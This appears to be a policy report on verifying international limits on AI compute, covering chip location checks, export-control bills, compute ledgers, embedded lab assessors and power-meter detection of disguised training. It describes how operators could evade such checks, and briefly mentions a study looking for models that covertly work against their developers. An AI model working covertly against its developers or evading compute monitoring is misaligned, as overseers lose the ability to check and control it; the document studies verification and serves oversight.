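Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 750 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could be in Malaysia but not in China, whose nearest territory, on Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If several servers time the chip's replies, the verifier can draw a circle around each server and narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles overlap.

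An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. A slow reply therefore proves little about the chip's location. Even without deliberate delay, replies take longer than light would need, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip 300 km away might easily take 5 milliseconds to answer, and the verifier could then only place it within 750 km of the server. Assuming fibre speed would reduce that distance to 500 km, but an operator using a radio link, which is faster than fibre, might then make a chip appear closer than it is.

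At best, the method reveals the country or region. It can't distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border, unless servers are nearby and the unexplained delay is well under a millisecond. Scher and Thiergart see this imprecision as an advantage, because an operator can show that a chip is where it should be without revealing the exact site or admitting inspectors.

The main weakness is the secret key. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer near the server, which would reply promptly and correctly while the real chip worked elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary* of the report warns that the makers of current chips did not design their security to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. A chip can also fail to reply. A missing reply alerts the verifier but doesn't show where the chip is, and broken or disconnected chips would cause many false alarms.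 Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip was running, or for whom.

Physical inspection could start almost at once, but unlike location checks, it requires the host country to let inspectors in. They could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras to show that no chips leave. An agreement made in a hurry would probably begin with inspectors and add location checks as chips that support them replace older ones.

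### Location rules and export controls

The United States may soon require some form of location check for its own reasons. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, says the draft allows inspections of facilities, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves. A company's statement about its own chips is far weaker evidence than a signed reply from the chips.

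The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, so it is weak evidence that the requirements are feasible, though the basic method is simple enough to make his account plausible.

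Nvidia also has software called Fleet Intelligence for customers who want to monitor their own chips. MIT Technology Review asked the company about it in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Such software can help an honest owner find missing hardware, but an owner who wants to hide chips can leave it off.

In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Pressure grew in early December, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang appeared before congressional committees (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control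 bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equivalent chips to China for at least 18 months. None of these bills had become law by 4 December.

Export rules have had trouble with chips that are better at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American limits. It counts as only 0.15 of an H100 by 8-bit arithmetic, but it has more and faster memory, which matters most when a model generates text. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States began to require licences in April 2025. Epoch AI counts them as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which implies roughly 1.5 million chips. For an inference cap, the H100-equivalent count could be several times too low.

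The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports. The United States now decides case by case whether to allow sales to China of the H200, which also has more memory than the H100. An agreement on inference would need its own list of chips, based on both their arithmetic performance and how many tokens they can produce.

Controls have also spread to countries that chips pass through. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced licensing requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. A month earlier, a Chinese reseller had advertised 80 Nvidia B300 servers held in Malaysia for delivery to Russia through Hong Kong. Three days after the new rules, the reseller told customers that having chips in stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong no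 longer guaranteed legal re-export.

Honest buyers bear part of the burden. Bankers said about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled, according to Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The title of the November rules, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, indicates that Washington is also concerned about who uses lawfully exported chips remotely from another country.

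### Searching for undeclared data centres

If chips are missing from the register, inspectors can look for the buildings that house them. How easy these are to spot depends partly on how much power the chips draw. The 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count would draw over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts each, not including cooling and the rest of the server hardware.

| Hidden H100-equivalents at one site | Power for the chips |
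|---|---|
| 100,000 | 67 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 6.7 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 0.67 megawatts |

A satellite can photograph the construction of a 67-megawatt site, along with its substation and cooling equipment. It can't identify the chips inside, so the site might be a data centre that hosts websites. A site drawing a few megawatts could fit inside an existing factory or military base. If someone split the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents evenly between 100 sites, the chips at each would draw about 4.4 megawatts.

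Electricity records could narrow the search, because AI chips in steady use draw power day and night. But some factories do too, and a cheating government may control the grid company's records or supply the site from its own generators. Records from foreign suppliers of transformers, cooling systems and network equipment are harder for that government to alter. They are most useful when combined with other evidence, for example when a firm with no declared data centre buys liquid cooling and a satellite image shows a new substation at its warehouse.

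In September 2026, Epoch AI's public catalogue of AI data centres covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Researchers have yet to locate the rest, although its owners mostly have no reason to hide it. Intelligence agencies have better sensors and more staff, but the size of this gap still suggests that searching for buildings is a poor substitute for counting chips.

Workers may be a better source of information than photographs. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, citing strong precedents in other fields. A data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, and a hidden chip factory needs many more workers. An agreement could give inspectors the right to interview these workers and protect those who come forward, though that protection would be weak in a country whose government was directing the violation.

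### Chips made before an agreement

Existing chips are the hardest to account for. A register can record new chips as they leave the factory, but millions of older ones have already passed through distributors, cloud companies and second-hand dealers. Many cannot securely report their location, and private firms in many countries hold their sales records. In a stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, a 10% error would be 2.2 million, about as many as China had at the end of 2025.

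If production continued at its recent pace, the problem would shrink quickly. With total compute growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip registered, chips from before the agreement would provide 38% of total compute after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. If a treaty instead froze or reduced the number of chips, these older chips would remain most of the total until they wore out, and hidden chips would keep their value for longer because rivals could not buy better ones.

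Each country could start by declaring all the chips it holds, and the parties could compare these declarations with manufacturers' sales records. An amnesty for smuggled chips would give companies a reason to report them, but it would also reward those that broke the export rules. Inspectors could then tag the declared chips or fit them with a second, secure processor that reports on them. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one such device in under two years. The parties would also have to agree on an estimate of how many chips remain undeclared, and set the cap low enough to be safe if that many were running in secret.

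## Cloud reporting and deciding whose inference it is

A register can show inspectors which country a chip is in, but the people using the chip may be somewhere else. For example, a user in state A might give a long job to a coding agent run by a company in state B. The agent calls a model that a laboratory in state C developed, and the model runs on H100s in state D that belong to a cloud company from state E. If the job takes 50 million tokens, the limit AISI gave its hacking agents, and each chip processes 2 million tokens an hour, the job uses 25 chip-hours. An agreement with national caps has to specify which state's cap those hours count against.

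### Four ways to charge the same chip-hours

| Rule | State charged | What gets counted twice | What nobody counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | D | Very little, since a chip is in one place at a time | Work on chips in countries outside the agreement |
| Chip owner | E | Leased chips, if both the owner and the tenant report them | Chips held through a company registered outside the agreement |
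| Developer | C | Models that one company trained and another modified | Open-weight models that people run themselves |
| User | A | Agents that hire other agents, if every buyer counts as a user | Resold access, users who hide their country, and work with no outside user |

None of these rules charges B, although the company there decides how many calls the agent makes before it gives up.

Each rule also gives somebody a reason to move. Under the host rule, D uses up its allowance on foreigners' work and may turn them away, while A can use as much compute as it can rent. Under the developer rule, a laboratory that sells well abroad uses up its country's cap. The user rule comes closest to counting inference against whoever benefits, but depends on the records that are hardest to check. Ownership is easier to establish, but can be a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI keeps separate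 counts of chips sold, chips owned and chips used, because some leading developers rent most of their compute from other companies.

The gaps get worse if each state picks its own rule. Suppose D has 100,000 chips, which supply 876 million chip-hours a year, and rents 30% of them to customers in A. A has 20,000 chips, which supply another 175 million, for a total of 1,051 million. If D leaves out its work for foreigners and A reports only the chips on its own soil, they declare 788 million, and 263 million go unreported, though neither state has lied. If D reports all its chips and A reports everything its residents use, they declare 1,314 million, counting the rented chip-hours twice.

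The same choice has come up in climate accounting. Under the UN climate convention, countries report the emissions from their own territory, so a country can lower its total by importing steel instead of making it.

The host rule still looks like the best basis for a cap, because inspectors can compare it with the chips they find. But it would leave a large gap in an agreement between the United States and China alone, because either side could rent chips in other countries without using its own allowance. On Epoch AI's figures, about 18% of the world's AI compute is in neither country. That was roughly 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about twice China's whole stock. The two governments could close the gap by counting those chips against the allowance of the renting company's home country, but then they would need to know who is renting.

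### What cloud and model providers can see

The companies in this chain see different parts of it:

| | Cloud company renting out chips | Provider selling a model's output | Company running the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Yes | In total; it has to divide them among customers | No |
| Tokens | No | Yes | For its own calls |
| Model | Usually not | Yes | The name under which the provider sells it |
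| Content | Not normally | Yes, unless the customer has opted out of storage | Yes |
| Final user | No | Not if the customer is another company | Usually, unless someone resells access |

The model provider has to divide chip-hours among customers because one chip processes many customers' requests at once. Any formula for this is partly arbitrary, since a long request with mostly cached input takes much less computation than an uncached request with the same number of tokens.

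A reseller can buy cloud capacity in bulk through one account and resell it to thousands of customers, while the cloud company sees a single large client with a valid address. Even an honest reseller may know only an email address and a payment card, and neither proves where a user is. To apply the user rule, the parties would have to make every reseller keep records, including resellers in countries that had not signed.

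Under zero data retention, an option that model providers offer to business customers, the provider does not store requests or answers after processing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to offer it for their most capable models. The provider can still count tokens, which it needs to do for billing, so a cap on volume could still work. A limit on what the model is used for would be harder to enforce, because an auditor could not read the customer's past requests.

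Customers can also split their work to stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this "compute structuring" and derive a way for cloud companies to detect it from what they can realistically observe. Their conclusion is harder to apply to inference, because separate requests don't have to exchange results as the pieces of a training run do. A customer who spreads requests over five cloud companies looks like an ordinary customer to each of them, and only someone who can see all five accounts can add up the total.

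### Customer checks and remote access in law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, the legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on a separate order from January 2021.

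Neither part would have helped much to count inference. The reports covered only training. The 2021 order defines a cloud infrastructure service as one that lets customers run software they choose, and someone who only sends questions to a hosted model isn't doing that.

American export law has a related gap. The Commerce Department's export bureau does not treat cloud computing services as exports, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. A Chinese company barred from buying a chip may therefore be able to rent the same chip in another country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote access, issue licences for it and penalise violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote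 Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

The act would authorize controls, but the bureau would still have to write the rules. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the House text would also require a finding that the use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. The definition matters because companies sell inference in several forms. A customer can rent chips, buy tokens from a hosted model, or pay a monthly fee for an agent. If the law covered only rented chips, a customer could get the same computation by buying tokens.

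In the meantime, the Commerce Department's November export rules give the US government some influence over who rents chips in Malaysia and the other countries the rules cover.

European and Chinese AI rules apply partly based on where users are. The EU's AI Act covers a foreign provider that puts a model on the EU market, and can cover a foreign AI system if people in the EU use its output. It doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers. China has required many online services to check users' real names since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. The Chinese government may therefore know more than the US government about who uses AI in its own country. But these laws only give a government information about companies and users under its own authority, and a rival government would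 still have to trust what that government reported.

### A ledger of all the compute

Dean and Larsen propose a much more complete record, which companies would keep themselves. Every job on a company's chips would get an entry with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Workload | Who ran it | What else the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
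| Inference for customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Internal key | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, and the workloads it watches |

For the three kinds of inference, the company would also keep the transcript, except under zero data retention.

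After converting the hours into H100-equivalents, the company would use AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training better models, and the internal inference that supports them. It also includes work that helps both safety and capabilities. Finally, the company would estimate its idle compute from spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.

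In the example that Dean and Larsen give, the result looks like this:

| Use | Before reallocation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer inference that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first and third rows add up to the 66% and 20% that the proposal treats as capabilities work. The "after" column is only an illustration. Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think would most likely be too short a delay to prevent a disaster.

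Companies might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with their methods and an estimate of the error. They would also describe perhaps 30 projects they had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each used. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen want it in a document that carries legal liability for false statements, such as a financial filing.

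The random sample could expose even a small deception. If capabilities research secretly made up 10% of the compute in that pool, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). In the example after reallocation, that research would use only about 1% of the company's compute. But the company writes the descriptions, and if readers recognized only one misleading description in ten, the chance of catching the company from any single report would fall to 26%. The chance of catching it at least once would rise over a year of reports, unless the company had found a way of describing its projects that fooled readers every time.

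### How much a 6% error would hide

Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The 6% is best treated as a design target, because it is their own estimate for a system that companies have yet to adopt, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

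Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Under a cap on research compute, even one as low as 15%, an error of that size would leave most of the slowdown intact. The same error matters much more under a ban on training. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of those is roughly 100,000. At 40% utilisation, that many could perform 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in under four hours, and 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, in about two weeks. An inspector enforcing such a ban therefore couldn't rely on the ledger's percentages and would have to know what particular clusters were running.

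The error might also have more than one source. A company that reported 7% of its compute as idle when the true figure was 3% would already have hidden four percentage points of its compute. Power meters could catch some of this, because busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones. Dean and Larsen worry most about work done on chips outside the company and capabilities research reported under another label. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, as staff learn which descriptions get a project approved more easily.

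### Inference that changes category later

The ledger has a field for inference that feeds into training, but a company may honestly enter "no" for a session and decide months later to train on it. That use never appears in the disclosures unless the company corrects the old ones.

This matters more after reallocation, when most of the compute goes to customers. In Dean and Larsen's second example, customers account for 52% of compute, and the company trains on 1%. If it eventually trained on a quarter of that customer inference, the capabilities share would be 32% instead of 20%. It isn't obvious that all 13 points should count, since the company would have served those customers anyway. But counting none of them would give companies a reason to get their training data by selling cheap access to people with useful problems.

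An agreement could require a company that trains on inference output to add the chip-hours that produced the output to its research total for the period when the training happens. The company would have to keep a link between each training dataset and the sessions it came from, and auditors would have to check the datasets for unlinked sessions. Zero data retention hides a customer's purpose from the auditor, but it would also settle how to classify the inference, because a provider that has actually deleted a session can't train on it later.

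### Agents that do research

The same coding agent may repair a billing system and later design a training experiment, so the ledger links each agent to the jobs it launched. If a research process starts 1,000 agents that use 25 chip-hours each, no single entry would attract attention, but an auditor who followed the links would find 25,000 chip-hours of research.

Without those links, an inspector would probably start with the largest jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that international inspectors sort jobs by compute and audit the biggest to check whether they are capabilities research. This should find large training runs but could miss the 1,000 agents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes moving resources away from automated AI research only if that research crosses a threshold for severe risk. This would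 require an even finer distinction, between research that people direct with AI tools and research that AI carries out largely alone.

The most awkward case is when one company does its research with another's model. Lifland points out that a company could use a publicly available model for research, either its own or a competitor's. Suppose laboratory X buys 10 million chip-hours' worth of tokens from laboratory Y and uses them to design its next model. Y reports the hours as serving customers, and X's ledger has no entry because X ran nothing on its own chips. The research appears in neither disclosure, even though both are accurate.

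The attribution problem also arises between companies. Y reports the inference run on its chips, but the research limit is meant to apply to the user of that inference. The simplest fix would be to require AI developers to declare the inference they buy and count it toward their research total unless they can show it had another purpose. The seller could confirm the amount from its billing records, but a developer could evade the rule by buying through a shell company or reseller unless customer checks worked well.

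The ledger also lacks some basic information that an agreement between states would need. It records the user's key and the type of chip, but not the chip's site or the customer's country. Without those two fields, the parties could not use it to apply the host rule or the user rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends replacing American limits with international ones as early as feasible, and expects the proposals to change when that happens.

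### Assessors inside the laboratories

A ledger's reliability depends on the people who check it, and two American companies have recently given outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like" access. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data and model architecture.

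An earlier METR project shows what such access can reveal about compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team saw figures on training compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR could hardly have ruled out that explanation from public data.

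The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. It gave compute information as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive, but compute use is what another government would want to see.

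OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed up four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists with their tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers, including during internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* sets out the plan).
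- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample saved versions of the model, practice attempts and monitoring records, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended.

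None of the four is responsible for determining how much compute OpenAI uses for each purpose. METR and Apollo Research come closest, since practice attempts are inference during training and Apollo's task covers internal use. Their samples could show what some of that inference was for, but not that OpenAI had disclosed all of it.

The terms would also worry a rival state. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group may not publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*,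 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two checks: that the visible compute follows the declared allocation, and that no hidden compute exists. People inside a laboratory are well placed to make the first check. They can read code, ask what a project is for and notice when its description doesn't fit. But they can do little about a data centre nobody has told them about, or a government that orders a company to keep two sets of records.

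Redaction might be less of an obstacle than it seems. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely even though much of the evidence stayed secret, and Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Inspectors under a treaty could likewise see the full ledger and tell their governments only whether the company had kept to its limit. China would have no reason to accept that verdict from an American nonprofit working at an American company's invitation, so each side would want its own inspectors on the team, where they would read the code and research plans of a rival's best laboratories. Governments may well refuse that, or allow it only for a few disputed projects, and measure the totals with instruments that reveal less.

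## Measuring declared data centres from outside

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so inspectors can learn something about what a data centre's chips are doing from a meter on its power supply, without seeing code, models or customers' text. They could use the readings to estimate how much computation ran, which matters for a cap on total compute, and to identify what kind it was, which matters for an agreement that bans training but allows inference. In tests from 2026, physical signals were much better for identifying the kind of computation than for measuring the amount.

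### Why a verifier would want its own meter

AI chips already record their own power draw, temperature and activity, but the operator controls the software that reads these measurements. A dishonest operator could invent the readings, or replay readings from permitted work while the chips do something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that better analysis can't fix this, because the data themselves would be false.

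*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists three protections that would make the counters trustworthy. The chip would need a way of reading them that the operator can't alter. It would have to sign each reading so that the operator can't reuse an old one. The monitoring software would have to prove that nobody had replaced it. These protections won't be ready soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

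Readings from a separate power meter never pass through the operator's chips or software, and inspectors can fit one to chips already in use. Both sides would still have to trust the meter, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two sides agree on one simple, open design. The operator could take apart a random sample to look for spying equipment, while inspectors checked the seals for tampering. Inspectors would read the logs on site under supervision, so the meters would need no internet connection. Inspectors would also search for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the power readings with the site's cooling equipment.

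Operators have good reason to worry about spying, because researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameters of models, and even users' text. A meter that takes fewer readings a second should reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their results barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so an agreement could limit the sampling rate without making detection much worse.

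The parties also have to decide where to put the meters. Measuring each chip gives the smallest errors but could require millions of devices and changes to the servers. Metering each rack or building is cheaper, but the readings include power used by fans, network equipment and other machines.

### How much computation ran

Chip-hours are the easiest total to check, because a meter on each server can show roughly how long its chips were busy. This is another reason to write a cap in chip-hours.

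Counting operations is harder. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates how many chip-hours an efficient operator would need for the declared work and asks about any extra chip-hours used. For inference, this could lead to serious false accusations. The day of service for which DeepSeek published figures took about 43,500 chip-hours, with the chips running at roughly 10% of their peak rate. A verifier that expected 18%, the highest rate implied by the FlashProve comparison, would conclude that the work needed only about 25,000 chip-hours and that DeepSeek had used the other 18,500 for undeclared work.

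The verifier could instead try to work out the number of operations from the power draw:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A chip draws some power, called overhead, without doing any computation. The energy it uses per operation also varies, which makes it difficult to infer the amount of computation from power use. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues reported measurements on an Nvidia A100 that ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format, with 32-bit operations using about 13.5 times as much energy as 8-bit ones. The data being processed changed the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Voltage probably adds a factor of about 1.5, though the researchers could not vary it. The operator controls all three, and a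 power meter doesn't show any of them, so the same reading could come from very different amounts of computation.

The researchers express this uncertainty as beta (β), the largest amount of covert compute that a power trace cannot exclude. They measure it in units of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran in that format. The verifier would have to check the format separately by rerunning some of the work.

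In their main example, an A100 declares 16-bit work and may secretly run 8-bit work as well. The calculation uses these measurements and published speeds:

- The declared work costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.
- The cheapest covert work costs 0.51 picojoules per operation.
- The overhead can vary by 41.2 watts.
- The chip can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones.

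The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could produce, including work at the highest cost and with the highest overhead. A cheating operator can run the declared work at the lowest cost and overhead, and spend the difference on covert operations. If the declared work uses a share h of the chip's 16-bit capacity, the energy saved is enough for covert work of

(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 × h + 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 2.14h + 0.26

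The covert work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Because 8-bit operations run twice as fast, that limit is 2 × (1 − h). More declared work gives the operator more energy to hide behind but leaves it less time, so the worst case is where the two limits meet, at h = 0.42. There,

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) = 2 × 2.40 ÷ 4.14 = 1.16

A chip running at 42% of capacity performs about 131 trillion declared operations a second. Using data that takes less power to process saves 143 watts, and low overhead saves another 41. The 184 watts saved are enough to power 361 trillion covert operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

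The limit of 1.16 is pessimistic because it sets every uncertain quantity to the value that helps the operator most, and perhaps no real schedule could achieve all of those values at once. The researchers therefore built a schedule that could run. They compared an honest run with a cheating run that used about the same energy and found that the cheating run could hide 0.41 of the chip's capacity without failing the energy test. The true worst case on this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even at 0.41 a meter by itself would be a weak check on a cap.

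However, much of the hidden capacity might be useless. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which does no useful computation. In tests, 8-bit layers of a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Using that energy figure in the formula lowers β from 1.16 to about 0.40. Keeping the original figure but knowing that the covert work uses 16-bit numbers, as large-scale training probably would, lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66.

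Further knowledge about the declared work can reduce β much more. Each row below adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Covert work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
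| The chip stays warm, with a model loaded, throughout | 0.059 |

The second row shows a large obstacle. A chip's energy per operation changes with its clock speed and voltage, so the verifier must know what clock speed the operator used. Trusted clock readings, locked clocks or an antenna beside the rack might reveal it, but no verifier can use any of these yet. Without them, β stays at about 1 even if the verifier reruns all the declared work. The β of 0.34 also depends on the verifier's chips using almost exactly as much energy as the operator's. Measurements on three further A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but the researchers also consider a larger mismatch of 0.2 picojoules for chips from different makers, which would raise β to 0.54.

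Even the smallest figure leaves room for a violation at a large site. If an operator could hide 5.9% of capacity on each of 100,000 A100s, the covert operations would reach 10^24, the ceiling on training in MIRI's draft treaty, in about six days. It would be difficult to run one training job on such a small share of each of so many chips. But nobody has worked out β for a whole site, where the operator can choose which chips do the declared work. The measurements came from the A100's own energy counter, which the researchers could trust in a laboratory. An external meter would also register losses in the power supply, which would increase the uncertainty.

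### Telling training from inference

Inference only requires a chip to run the model forward on some text. Training also requires it to work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run, and then to update the parameters. The update mostly moves data, so it tends to appear as a short dip in power.

When Ansari reviewed the evidence in April 2026, no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power. Researchers had also not systematically tested workload classifiers against operators who disguise training. Two studies have since done much of this work by training a classifier on labelled examples of training and other work:

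| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Coil around a chip's power cables | Nine counters inside the chip |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H200 | Nine types of Nvidia chip, in groups of up to eight |
| Task | Separate training, inference and non-AI work | Separate training from everything else |
| Accuracy | 97% | 98.2% |
| Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 43–87% |

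Dilution, which mixes a little training into a lot of inference, was the hardest class to detect in both studies. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule looks for the power dip when the parameters change. Their classifier caught each of the other three classes at least 99% of the time, even when it had seen no examples of that class. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator that avoided detection would still lose much of the benefit.

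In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests, the evader knew exactly how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Once the training data included examples of an evasion, the classifier caught every instance of it. This favours a verifier that can keep updating its classifier, but only against methods it has discovered.

Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, because the chips exchange data in recognisable patterns. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training on groups of up to eight chips. This is encouraging because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips. But the classifier used data from on-chip counters, so an agreement could rely on it only if the counters had the protections described above.

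False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed training. Rahman and Tajdari reported a false-positive rate of about 3%. If a site had 100,000 chips, all running inference, checking each chip once would wrongly flag around 3,000. A verifier could wait for repeated alarms from neighbouring chips, but neither study shows how well this would work on a large site.

### Recognising the declared work

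A verifier may be able to detect training without any examples of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The test used 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts or generating text, plus idle time.

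The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. These results are better than the trained classifiers' results on disguised work, but the tests didn't include the kind of dilution that the classifiers had handled worst.

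One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle time, so the false alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 false alarms an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

The monitor depends on a reference recording of the declared work, which the verifier makes on the operator's chips. If that recording leaves something out, the omission can be obvious. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

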